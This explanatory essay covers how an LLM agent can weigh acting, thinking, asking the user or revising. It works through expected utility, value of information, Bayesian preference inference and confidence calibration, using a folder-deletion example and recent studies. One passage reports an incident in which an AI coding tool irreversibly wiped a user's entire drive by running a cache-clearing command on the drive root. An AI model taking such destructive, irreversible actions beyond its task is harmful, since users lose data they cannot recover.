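# How a planning agent can divide its effort between thinking, asking and revising, given its confidence in what the user wants and the stakes

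## The choice between acting, thinking, asking and revising

An assistive agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as booking a flight, tidying a disk or changing a piece of software. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), which reads the request, draws up a plan and issues the commands. The request rarely contains everything the plan depends on. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and whether the traveller will accept a layover. The agent has to fill such gaps, and the harm from a wrong guess can range from brief annoyance to the loss of everything on a disk.

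Before it finishes a task, the agent has roughly five options. It can act on its best guess, think longer, look for evidence (for example, by opening files or searching old messages), ask the user to clarify the request or their preferences, or revise what it has already made. For an LLM, thinking longer means writing out more reasoning before it answers. Researchers call the computation a trained model uses while answering a task *test-time compute*, and usually count it in tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads and writes. Every option has a drawback, though acting at once has one only if the guess is wrong. Choosing among them is a problem in decision theory, the core of which dates from the 1960s.

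### The old project folder

Suppose a user says "clear out the old project folder", which could mean "delete it" or "archive it". The agent's *belief* is the probability it gives to each thing the user might want, here 90% for deleting and 10% for archiving. Its *confidence* is the probability of its leading guess, here 90%. Estimating these probabilities and judging whether to trust them are both hard problems, but for now we assume the probabilities are correct.

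The outcomes also need values. Doing what the user wants is worth 1. Archiving the folder when the user wanted it gone is worth 0.5, since the folder is out of sight but still takes up space. Leaving it alone is worth 0. Deleting it when the user wanted an archive is worth −L, where L is 1 if there is a backup, for the nuisance of restoring the files, and 100 if there isn't. These numbers are arbitrary, and only their proportions matter, so doubling all of them would not change any decision.

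*Stakes* here means how much worse the outcome is if the agent acts on a wrong guess rather than a right one, which depends partly on whether anyone can undo the harm. For deletion, this difference is 1 + L, so the stakes rise with L. They are 2 with a backup (L = 1) and 101 without one (L = 100).

The *expected utility* of an action is its value averaged over the belief. For deletion that is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L.

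| Action | User wants deletion (90%) | User wants an archive (10%) | Expected utility with a backup | Expected utility without a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | −L | 0.8 | −9.1 |
| Archive | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should delete if there is a backup and archive if there isn't. In both cases it considers deletion nine times as likely to be what the user wants, so the best action does not always match its best guess.

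Deleting has a higher expected utility than archiving only when the agent's confidence that the user wants deletion exceeds (1 + L)/(1.5 + L). Deleting wrongly loses 1 + L compared with archiving, and archiving wrongly loses 0.5 compared with deleting. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, which comes to 80% with a backup and about 99.5% without. A fixed rule such as "act once you are 90% sure" would therefore let the agent delete at 90% confidence, which is right with a backup but badly wrong without one. Dong and colleagues similarly criticize agents that keep asking until their confidence passes a hand-chosen threshold, because someone has to retune it whenever the task or the penalty for asking changes.

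Suppose the agent can also ask the user. The *value of information* is how much getting an answer before acting raises expected utility, ignoring the time and bother of asking. If the answer is fully reliable, the agent will always do the right thing and get a utility of 1. Without the answer, its expected utility is 0.8 if there is a backup and 0.55 if there is none, so the answer is worth 0.20 with a backup and 0.45 without one. If the time and bother of a question reduce utility by 0.3, asking loses 0.10 with a backup and gains 0.15 without one, so the agent should ask only when there is no backup.

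The general method, which Dong and colleagues write out for LLM agents, has the same form. For each possible answer to a question, the agent works out what it would then believe and how much the best action would then be worth. It averages those values, weighting each by the probability of the answer, and subtracts the value of acting now. The result is the expected gain from asking. If no available question has an expected gain greater than the burden of asking it, the agent acts.

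An answer has value only when it changes what the agent does. With a backup, the agent would delete without asking, so the answer matters only in the one case in ten where it stops a mistaken deletion (10% × 2 = 0.20). Without a backup, the agent would archive, so the answer matters in the nine cases in ten where it allows a deletion the agent would not otherwise have risked (90% × 0.5 = 0.45). Archiving already protects the user from catastrophe in this second case, so asking only regains the convenience of deleting.

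The value of the answer therefore stops growing once the stakes are high enough. When L exceeds 3.5, the agent prefers archiving to deleting, and the answer is worth 0.45 however large L is. High stakes rule out the dangerous action, and whether to ask then depends on how good the safe alternative is. If the disk were full and archiving impossible, the agent could only delete the folder or leave it alone, and the same answer would be worth 0.9.

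The chance to revise affects the calculation in two ways. The low value of L in the backup case assumes that someone notices the mistake and restores the files. A correction from the user also gives the agent information, much as an answer does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that accounts for this by comparing asking first with acting first and getting feedback afterwards. In a question-answering test with simulated users who could easily correct a wrong answer, the agent often found no benefit in asking first. If the agent archives the files, the user can still say "no, just delete it", but if it deletes them without a backup, a correction comes too late to restore them.

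### What the moves cost

The comparison works only if every downside is measured in the same unit as the outcomes. The 0.3 for a question means the user would give up 30% of the value of a properly handled folder to avoid the interruption. Nobody knows such a number precisely, and it varies.

Attention is the cost that varies most with the moment. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set separate costs for reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong action. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz pointed out that unwanted help does more damage the more deeply the user is absorbed in something else. The folder shows how much can hang on this. If the user is sitting at the keyboard waiting, a question might cost 0.1, and then it pays even with a backup. If the user is in the middle of a presentation it might cost 0.6, and it does not pay in either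 case. (Without a backup the agent should then archive quietly, which is still a decent outcome.)

Tokens cost money and take machine time, typically little per step, though an agent may take a great many steps. Thinking is an attractive way to explore because, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) note in *Selecting Computations*, the resources a simulated trial uses usually don't depend on how good or bad the simulated action is. An agent can imagine deleting the folder with about as much computation as it takes to imagine archiving it. In a real trial, the agent also bears the consequences of the action, which are worse if the action is bad.

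Delay is easy to forget because standard models of planning assume the world doesn't change while the agent thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a drone, which has to spend energy holding its position while it plans, or else drift. For an old folder, a minute's delay hardly matters. Delay can also help when information is still coming in. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) considers agents that start working while the user is still speaking. Starting early gives them more time to compute, but they have to rely on incomplete evidence.

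Looking for evidence fits the same scheme. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) models an LLM agent that starts with a prior belief and can take exploratory steps before committing to an answer. Each step reduces the reward it receives for that answer. Searching the user's old messages for the word "archive" is one such step. It takes none of the user's attention, but it may find nothing.

### What the user wants, and how to do it

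The folder example contains only uncertainty about what the user wants. Real tasks add uncertainty about how to achieve it. An agent may be certain that the user wants the folder deleted and still be unsure whether its command points at the right path. These two uncertainties need different remedies, and a single confidence figure doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the agent is certain of what the user wants but only 95% sure of the path, and that deleting the wrong directory has a value of −100. The expected value of deleting is then 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100, or −4.05. Asking the user "do you want it deleted?" would not improve that.

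OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) records a similar case from November 2025, in which Google's Antigravity, a coding tool that takes instructions in ordinary language, irreversibly wiped a Greek photographer's whole D drive. A report in the AI Incident Database adds that he was building a program to sort his pictures by rating. When he asked about the loss, the agent replied that a command to clear the project's cache appeared to have targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder. A language model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but if this one was right, asking him whether to clear the cache would not have helped, because he would probably have said yes. Showing the exact command might have helped an experienced programmer, but he was not one. It would have been better for the agent to check the path itself or test the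 command without executing it.

Thinking suits this second kind of uncertainty because the agent can often work out from facts it already has whether a command hits the right directory. What the user wants is a fact about someone else, which the agent may be unable to work out by thinking. Dong and colleagues say of the London flight that no amount of model capability can resolve the ambiguity without external input.

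That is nearly right but slightly too strong, because an agent often holds evidence about the user that it has not fully used. Dong and colleagues test agents on a record of the user's past flight choices, from which a model can infer something about the user's preferences on price and stops without asking. The folder agent might similarly have a message from March in its context saying that the auditors will want the project files next year. If it has overlooked the message, thinking may bring it to light and lower the agent's confidence in deletion from 90% to 20%. A perfect reasoner would have drawn that conclusion on reading the message and would gain nothing from further thought. Real agents fall short of this, so thinking has some value for them even on questions about the user. It stops helping once the agent has taken all its evidence into account. If nothing the agent has bears on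 the choice between deleting and archiving, an hour of reasoning should leave the belief at 90 to 10, and a rise to 99% would be unjustified.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) makes a related distinction between acquiring missing evidence, transforming evidence that is in an unhelpful form, and probing a system to see how it responds. Sorting the folder's files by date last opened would be a transformation, and running the delete command on a test copy would be a probe. Asking the user is a way to acquire missing evidence, which transforming the existing evidence can't supply.

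Some evidence suggests that current models blur this difference. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their agent with general-purpose reasoning models and found that the general-purpose models asked for fewer clarifications at higher *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Asking less would be fine if the extra reasoning had found the answer in the available evidence, but the general-purpose agents were worse than the purpose-built one at judging whether another clarification would help. The users in these tests were simulated, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to real conversations.

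### Where the ideas come from

The method for valuing an answer before hearing it comes from business statistics. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) asked when a manager should pay for a sample before making a decision. Their method, "preposterior analysis", takes each result the sample might give, finds the best act for that result, and averages the values. The folder calculation is a small example of this. Raiffa and Schlaifer also objected to fixed cut-offs, complaining that in most statistical practice people held .05 and .95 in "superstitious awe". They acknowledged that the decision maker first has to pick the options worth comparing by intuition. The analysis ranks only those options, so an agent that never thinks of archiving will not find it by calculating.

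Howard developed the idea as "information value theory" in 1966. According to Hay and colleagues, Matheson extended it from gathering information to computing in 1968, and I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way in the same year. Russell and Wefald worked this out fully in papers up to 1991 and tried it on the board game Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes their *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computing. The value of information, as defined above, does not subtract such a penalty.

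Horvitz applied the theory in LookOut, a program that read incoming email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Based on that probability and the values of the possible outcomes, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz showed that this choice depends on two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Users could change the values or set the thresholds directly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week, because a less complete but correct action leaves the user less to undo.

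The folder example also has two such thresholds. If asking a question subtracts 0.3 from the payoff, asking is worth 0.7 at any level of confidence, provided the answer is reliable. With a backup, the agent should archive the folder when its confidence that the user wants it deleted is below 60%, ask between 60% and 85%, and delete above 85%. Without a backup, the lower threshold stays at 60% and the upper one rises to about 99.7%.

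## Inferring what a user wants, and how sure to be

The thresholds for the folder are useful only if the agent's confidence is well founded, and the 90% in the example so far was just an assumption. In practice, an agent has to infer what the user wants, and how sure to be, from what the user has chosen, corrected and said. The standard method combines Bayes' rule with an assumption about how people choose.

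### From a choice to a belief

Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by its *likelihood*, which is how probable the user's behaviour would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing the results by their total makes them add up to 100% again. To get the likelihoods, the agent needs a model of human choice, and the usual one is the Boltzmann model, which comes from physics:

P(choice | preference) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

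The reward is what an option is worth to someone with that preference. β (beta) measures how reliably choices reveal preferences. At β = 0 people choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick their best option. Real people fall in between because they hurry, click the wrong thing or don't compare all the options.

Suppose the folder agent initially considers it equally likely that the user prefers finished projects deleted or archived. It then finds that the user deleted another finished project last month. Let deleting be better than archiving by 1 for a user who prefers deletion, and worse by 1 for a user who prefers archiving. With two options, the formula gives the probability of deleting as 1/(1 + exp(−β × advantage)), where the advantage is how much better deleting is than archiving. At β = 2, a user who prefers deletion would delete 88% of the time, and a user who prefers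 archiving would delete 12% of the time. Since the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the agent is now 88% confident that the user prefers deletion. At β = 0.5, the probabilities of deleting are 62% and 38%, so the agent is only 62% confident.

| Deletions observed | Confidence at β = 2 | Confidence at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 88% |

This difference can change what the agent does. If the folder has a backup and asking carries a penalty of 0.3, the agent should ask when its confidence is between 60% and 85% and delete above that. After observing the same single deletion, an agent that assumes β = 2 deletes the folder, while one that assumes β = 0.5 asks. Confidence depends on what the agent assumes about the person as well as on the data.

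Doubling the rewards in the Boltzmann formula has the same effect as doubling β, whereas doubling every value in the earlier utility table changed no decision. Multiplying likelihoods also treats each choice as independent evidence. If the user deleted four folders at once because a colleague told them to, the agent should count that as closer to one choice than four.

A correction is also a choice, because the user could have left the agent's work alone or changed it differently. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The model assumes that people want a better movement with little effort, so a push is evidence that the improvement was worth the effort. By the same logic, silence is weak evidence of approval, since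 the user may not have noticed the mistake or may not think it worth fixing.

A message is harder to fit into the formula because it has no obvious reward. The agent needs another way to estimate how likely a person with each preference would be to write it, and a language model can do this.

### When the right preference is missing from the list

Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses on the agent's list with one another but doesn't check whether any of them is true. Suppose the folder's owner likes to hand finished projects to a colleague, which is not on the list. For a user who likes deletion, deleting has a reward of 1, and archiving and handing over each have a reward of −1. For a user who likes archives, archiving has a reward of 1, deleting −1, and handing over −0.5, since the files at least survive.

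The user now hands over three projects in a row. With β fixed at 2, each handover had a probability of 1.8% under the first hypothesis and 4.7% under the second. Only the ratio of these probabilities affects the result, so the agent ends up 95% confident that the user likes archives, even though it considered each handover very unlikely under both hypotheses.

Bobu and colleagues avoid this by estimating β together with the preference. They took the idea from work on predicting where pedestrians will walk, in which a robot trusts its forecasts less when a person's movements look improbable. In the folder example, suppose the agent starts by considering β = 2 and β = 0.5 equally likely. At the lower value, the probability of a handover is 21% under one hypothesis and 26% under the other, so a low β explains the user's behaviour much better under both. After three handovers, the agent assigns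 99.6% probability to the low value, and its confidence in archiving is only 64%. It still doesn't know that the user wants to hand the files over, but a low β under every hypothesis suggests that its list of hypotheses may be incomplete.

They tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 ways of weighing three aims (moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop), each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right preference with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. They then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, an aim the robot's list did not include. As the researchers had hoped, the robot spread its belief evenly over the list and put most of it on the lowest values of β.

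The warning did not always appear. When the person was in a different position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the aim was to avoid the laptop. The robot was also unsure after a single demonstration of staying close to the table, even though that aim was on its list, because its formula favoured lowering the cup immediately and most people lowered it gradually. It inferred the aim correctly when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

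A robot that responds to pushes has to update almost at once, so the researchers used a shortcut in which the robot compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. If the robot knows about a cup's height but not its tilt, someone straightening the cup may change its height a little, but with a larger push than that change required, so β comes out low.

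In a separate study, 12 people corrected one robot that used a fixed β and another that estimated it. When the corrections concerned something the robot knew about, the two did not differ significantly. When they concerned something it didn't know about, the robot that estimated β was significantly closer to the target behaviour. Participants also reported less unintended learning from that robot, but they did not rate it higher on completing the task or on understanding what they wanted. These ratings fit the method, which stops the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction but doesn't help it work out what the person meant.

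A low β can mean that a preference is missing from the robot's list or that its model of how people choose is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish the two. They also expect gaps to be harder to detect in richer lists, because with enough hypotheses there may always be one that fits a single observation. The robot then needs many varied observations to detect the gap.

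If the gap shows, the robot can ignore the correction or stop and ask. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) develops the second option. When the estimated β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature by moving the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop outwards. A neural network learns the feature from these movements, and the robot then reinterprets the original correction with the new feature included. In their experiments, this needed less human input than learning from full demonstrations, and what the robot learned carried over better to new positions. A robot can also use the same signal in shared control, where it steers together with a person. If none of the goals it knows explains the person's movements, it can stop helping and give back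 control.

### Hypotheses written in words

A few numbers can describe what someone wants from a robot arm, but not everything a user might ask of an assistant. An LLM agent can instead write its hypotheses as sentences. For the folder, it might suppose that the user wants the files deleted, wants them archived, or mainly wants to free up disk space. The model gives each hypothesis a weight. When a new message arrives, it estimates how likely the user would be to write that message under each hypothesis, then updates the weights using Bayes' rule.

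Suppose the weights are 50% that the user wants deletion, 40% that they want an archive and 10% that they mainly want space, and the user adds "I need the space by tonight". The model might put the chance of such a remark at 20%, 5% and 60% under those three goals. Multiplying each weight by its chance gives 0.10, 0.02 and 0.06, and dividing by the total gives updated weights of 56%, 11% and 33%. Archiving on the same disk now looks like a poor choice, while moving the folder to an external drive is worth considering. The value-of-information calculation starts from these updated weights.

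β no longer appears in the formula, but the assumption behind it is still there in the likelihoods. A model that put the chances at 90% for one kind of user and 1% for another would be treating a casual remark as very reliable evidence. The problem of the missing hypothesis also remains, because the weights add up to 100% however badly all the sentences fit. One safeguard would be to add "something else" to the list and give it a moderate likelihood for every message, so that it gains weight whenever the other hypotheses fit poorly.

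A simpler design skips the multiplication and has the model reread the whole conversation and output new weights. However, the new weights may not follow from the old ones, and the model may count the same remark twice.

The probabilities that an LLM computes for each token as it writes are a poor source for the weights, because they measure how likely the model is to write a description rather than how likely the description is to be true of the user. The probability of a description is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer descriptions tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 50%, a description of four tokens gets 6% and one of eight tokens gets 0.4%, even if they describe the same wish.

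Synonyms are also a problem, because they split the probability of one meaning between several words. If the model gives "delete" 35%, "remove" 25% and "archive" 40%, then "archive" is the most probable word, even though "delete" and "remove" both mean getting rid of the files and together have 60%. Labelling the hypotheses A, B and C and comparing the probabilities of the letters avoids both problems, but the order of the options may then affect the result. The model can also state its weights as percentages, but these also need to be checked against what users turn out to want.

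### Questions the evidence leaves open

Sometimes the evidence doesn't favour any answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models released in 2025 could recognise this. They gave the models ranked preferences and asked matched pairs of questions, where the rankings settled one question and left the other open. The only correct answer to an open question was that the information was insufficient.

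If someone ranks four items A, B, C and D from best to worst, we know they prefer A to C. But the ranking doesn't settle whether they would rather have A and D or B and C, because that depends on how much better A is than the others. On such comparisons, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. Few responses mentioned that this was an assumption, and counting those few as correct barely changed the gap between questions the ranking settles and those it leaves open.

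Accuracy on open questions was far lower than on settled ones, and close to zero in several settings. The gap was smallest when an item was missing from a list, which is easy to notice. It was largest for comparisons, where the model had to work out that the stated preferences did not imply an answer.

Adding "if known" to the question made the models more likely to report missing information on some tasks, and offering "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option helped more. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose that option when the answer was settled, at least on questions about incomplete rankings. So a model that reports missing information more often isn't necessarily better at recognising when information is missing.

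When a question had an answer, letting the models write and run code eliminated the errors that came from long lists. But on the open questions about bundles and rankings, the answers were always wrong, because the models wrote their assumption into the program. If an agent does this, the user has no sign that it guessed, because the program runs correctly and returns a definite result. The test used formal rankings and older models, so the rates may not apply to everyday requests or newer systems.

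### Learning about one user from a few comparisons

An assistant that serves many people can use what it has learned from others to interpret a new user's choices. It usually does this with a *reward model*, which scores possible responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The standard reward model uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options and β fixed at 1. It scores responses the same way for every user, so if half the users like formal answers and half like casual ones, the two styles score about equally, which suits neither group.

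*Reward factorization* personalises the scores by splitting them into several shared scoring functions, which might reflect brevity or formality, and weighting those functions separately for each user. The weights are hard to estimate because each person provides little data. In PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models, the average user has only 5.7 conversations. Earlier methods still estimated a single set of weights for each user, without indicating how reliable it was.

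*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each user by a probability distribution. The method turns each comparison the user has made into a bell curve whose centre is the apparent preference and whose width is the uncertainty. It then combines the curves, giving narrower ones more influence. Four equally informative comparisons produce a combined curve half as wide as each individual curve. The method compares the combined curve with a set of shared preference types, also represented by bell curves, and gives the closest types more weight.

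When the method predicts which of two responses a user will prefer, it is less confident if the scoring functions disagree. It divides the average score difference by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of that difference across the functions, and then converts the result into a probability. Suppose a user has equal weights on two functions, and one scores the first response 4 points higher while the other scores both responses equally. The average difference is 2, which would give a probability of 88% without the adjustment. The variance is 4, so the method predicts 78% instead, much as if it had lowered β.

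This correction captures only part of the uncertainty. It measures disagreement between the scoring functions, so a user whose weight falls entirely on one function gets no correction, even if that weight is based on a single comparison. The width of the user's curve affects the prediction only through the weights.

On simulated users with very diverse preferences, the method predicted 95.3% of choices correctly, against 90.4% for the shared Bradley-Terry model. Four earlier personalised methods did worse than the shared model on this test. One of them reached 94.4% on users it had trained on but only 81.1% on new ones, so accuracy on known users may not carry over to new ones. Real people's choices remained hard to predict. On PRISM, the shared model scored 60.1% and the new method improved on that by less than three points.

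Lee and colleagues also compared calibration. The table gives the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, in percentage points.

| Data | Shared Bradley-Terry model | Variational reward factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| PRISM | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Summaries, 100 comparisons per user | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Summaries, 150 comparisons per user | 11.6 | 12.2 |

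The improvement on PRISM is large. The result for simulated users varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise. With 150 comparisons per user, the new method was slightly worse, which fits the idea that modelling uncertainty helps most when data are scarce. But the comparison doesn't include the other personalised methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from representing uncertainty and how much from personalisation itself.

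### Preferences that change

All these methods treat the user's preference as fixed, which makes old evidence hard to overcome. If a user has made five choices that point to one preference, it takes five equally strong choices in the other direction just to bring the agent back to 50%. A simple remedy is to allow for some chance that the preference has changed since the last conversation. With two hypotheses and a 10% chance of a switch, the agent can never start a new conversation more than 90% confident. At β = 2, one contrary choice then lowers its confidence to about 55%, and asking seems much more worthwhile.

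*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies whether language models adjust in this way. It distinguishes established, uncertain and revised preferences. In one example, a fictional user books three-star hotels, then says of a coming reunion that "we might push the boat out a bit". That remark makes the three-star preference uncertain, and once the user's taste has moved to four stars, the old preference is out of date.

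Annotators first chose the replies they preferred in 500 dialogues in five languages, with three annotators each. They chose replies that simply acted on the preference 90.4% of the time when it was established, 8.5% when it was uncertain, and 6.2% when it had been revised. When it was uncertain, they divided almost evenly between an open question, a check that the preference still held, and a reply that offered several options. When it had been revised, they chose replies that openly acknowledged the change slightly more often than the other three.

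They then tested eight models on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation, counting a reply as suitable if it mainly used one of the approaches people had favoured. The models could usually recognise a suitable reply among four candidates but often failed to write one.

| State of the preference | Chose a suitable reply (chance is 50%) | Wrote a suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% |
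| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% |

The most common mistake was to keep acting on the old preference, which was the main approach in 59% of replies when the preference was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. The models could write the other kinds of reply, since they followed instructions to use a particular approach 95% of the time. Many replies mixed approaches, for example by acting on the old preference and adding a question. Giving credit for any suitable element raised the scores to 49.1% for uncertain preferences and 57.4% for revised ones, still far below the 90.0% for established preferences under the same rule.

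Telling the models which preferences were established, uncertain or revised made almost no difference. Worked examples improved replies to revised preferences by 4.7 points but made replies to established ones 3.4 points worse, so the models had mostly become more cautious in general. In four smaller models, the researchers could read the state of the preference from the internal activity with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But artificially strengthening or removing that signal hardly changed the replies, so it seems to have little influence on what these models write.

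Training helped more. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, raised the four models' average share of suitable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Adding a reward for matching the model's internal choice of approach to what people prefer in each state raised it to 65.5%. These figures come from simulated users and automated judges, although human annotators agreed well with the judges.

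The scoring also leaves out the stakes. Dey and colleagues count any question about an established preference as a mistake, which makes sense for a restaurant tip. But if the agent is about to delete a folder with no backup, even a user who has always preferred deletion might be glad to be asked first.

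## Measuring and correcting an agent's confidence

Suppose the old project folder has a backup and the agent is 90% confident that the user wants the folder deleted. It expects a utility of 0.8 from deleting and a net 0.7 from asking, so it deletes. But if users in this situation want deletion only 70% of the time, the expected utility of deleting is actually 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1, or 0.4. The agent then loses 0.3 on average by not asking, and has no sign that its confidence is too high.

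Overconfidence does harm only when it moves the agent across a threshold. Without a backup, the agent asks at both 90% and 70% confidence, so stating 90% when the true figure is 70% does no harm. Close to a threshold, a much smaller error can be far worse. An agent that is 99.8% confident deletes the folder even without a backup, and if the true figure is 98%, the expected utility is 0.98 − 0.02 × 100, or −1.02. Underconfidence does less harm in this example. With a backup, an agent that states 70% when the true figure is 90% asks needlessly and gets 0.7 instead of 0.8.

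### Calibration and ranking

Finding such errors requires comparing many stated confidences with what turned out to be true. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts guesses into bins by stated confidence and measures the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right guesses. It then averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of guesses. If an agent makes 100 guesses at 90% confidence and 70 are right, all the guesses fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

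The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If an agent states 90% confidence every time but is right 70% of the time, its score is 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25. It would also score 0.25 if it always stated 50%, and 0.21 if it always stated 70%.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right guesses from its wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states 70% and is right 70% of the time. Measuring how well confidence ranks right guesses above wrong ones takes a separate metric, usually the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right guess has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half,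 so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The table compares four agents that each handle 100 folders with backups. For each agent, the user wants 70 of the folders deleted. The last two agents can divide the folders into 50 where deletion is right 90% of the time and 50 where it is right 50% of the time.

| Stated confidence in deletion | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
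| 90% for all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 90% for one half, 50% for the other | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.775 |
| 99% for one half, 95% for the other | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The third agent does best because it deletes the clear cases and archives the doubtful ones without asking the user. The fourth ranks the cases equally well, but both of its confidence figures are above the 85% threshold, so it deletes everything. An agent that chooses between acting and asking needs both good ranking and good calibration.

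### Where the number comes from

A model produces token probabilities along with its answer, but many commercial services don't reveal them. They have the problems with length and synonyms described earlier, and they are also misleading when a model reasons before it answers. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it out, so the words of that answer get probabilities close to 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model trained to reason about questions that draw on several paragraphs. Of the seven methods compared, the average token probability of the answer was best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was 0.36.

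Any model can state its confidence as a number, and doing so takes only a few tokens. The number tends to be too high. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, though reasoning models gave more finely graded estimates. Stated numbers can also be too coarse to rank answers. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, cite earlier work in which GPT-4 gave 0.9 for half of its answers across 12 datasets. They showed models two questions with their answers, asked which answer they were more confident in, and turned many such comparisons into scores with methods like the Elo ratings used in chess. These scores ranked answers better than stated numbers did for the five models tested, all from 2024 or earlier. But the method needs many comparisons, and an agent would have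 to convert an Elo score to a probability before checking it against a threshold such as 85%.

A model's reported confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 how sure they were of fixed answers to 99 trivia questions. Rephrasing the request without changing its meaning shifted reported confidence by 4 to 8 points on average and moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold.

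Another option is to have the model answer several times and count how often the answers agree. Each extra answer takes about as much compute as the first, and answers from one model share its misconceptions. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers per question, and all three repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement was worse than stated confidence at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79 against 0.96 and 0.94. The test contained too few errors for these figures to be precise.

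Agreement between samples is even weaker evidence of what a user wants. If five samples all favour deletion, the model's guess is firm, but the user may want something else. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a variant that is closer to what the agent needs. The model sees examples of one person's choices and predicts what that person would prefer, then does the same for other people. Agreement between these predictions gives some idea of how much real people would differ.

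The fourth source is a separate predictor trained on answers already marked right or wrong. It can be a second language model or a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the first model's internal activity. Damani and colleagues tried both. Their second model, a classifier as large as the first, had an ECE of 0.07 on questions like those it was trained on, but 0.24 on six other question sets. The probe's ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.38. The probe takes little compute, while the classifier requires running a second large model for every answer.

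### Rescaling confidence on past cases

The simplest correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its figures afterwards. Someone collects cases that played no part in the model's training, records the stated confidence and whether the guess was right, and fits a curve from one to the other. *Platt scaling* uses this curve:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × log-odds + b)))

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the stated confidence. The fitting procedure picks the w and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. *Temperature scaling* is a simpler method which, with two options, sets b to zero and w to 1/T, where T is the temperature. A T above 1 pulls every stated confidence towards 50%.

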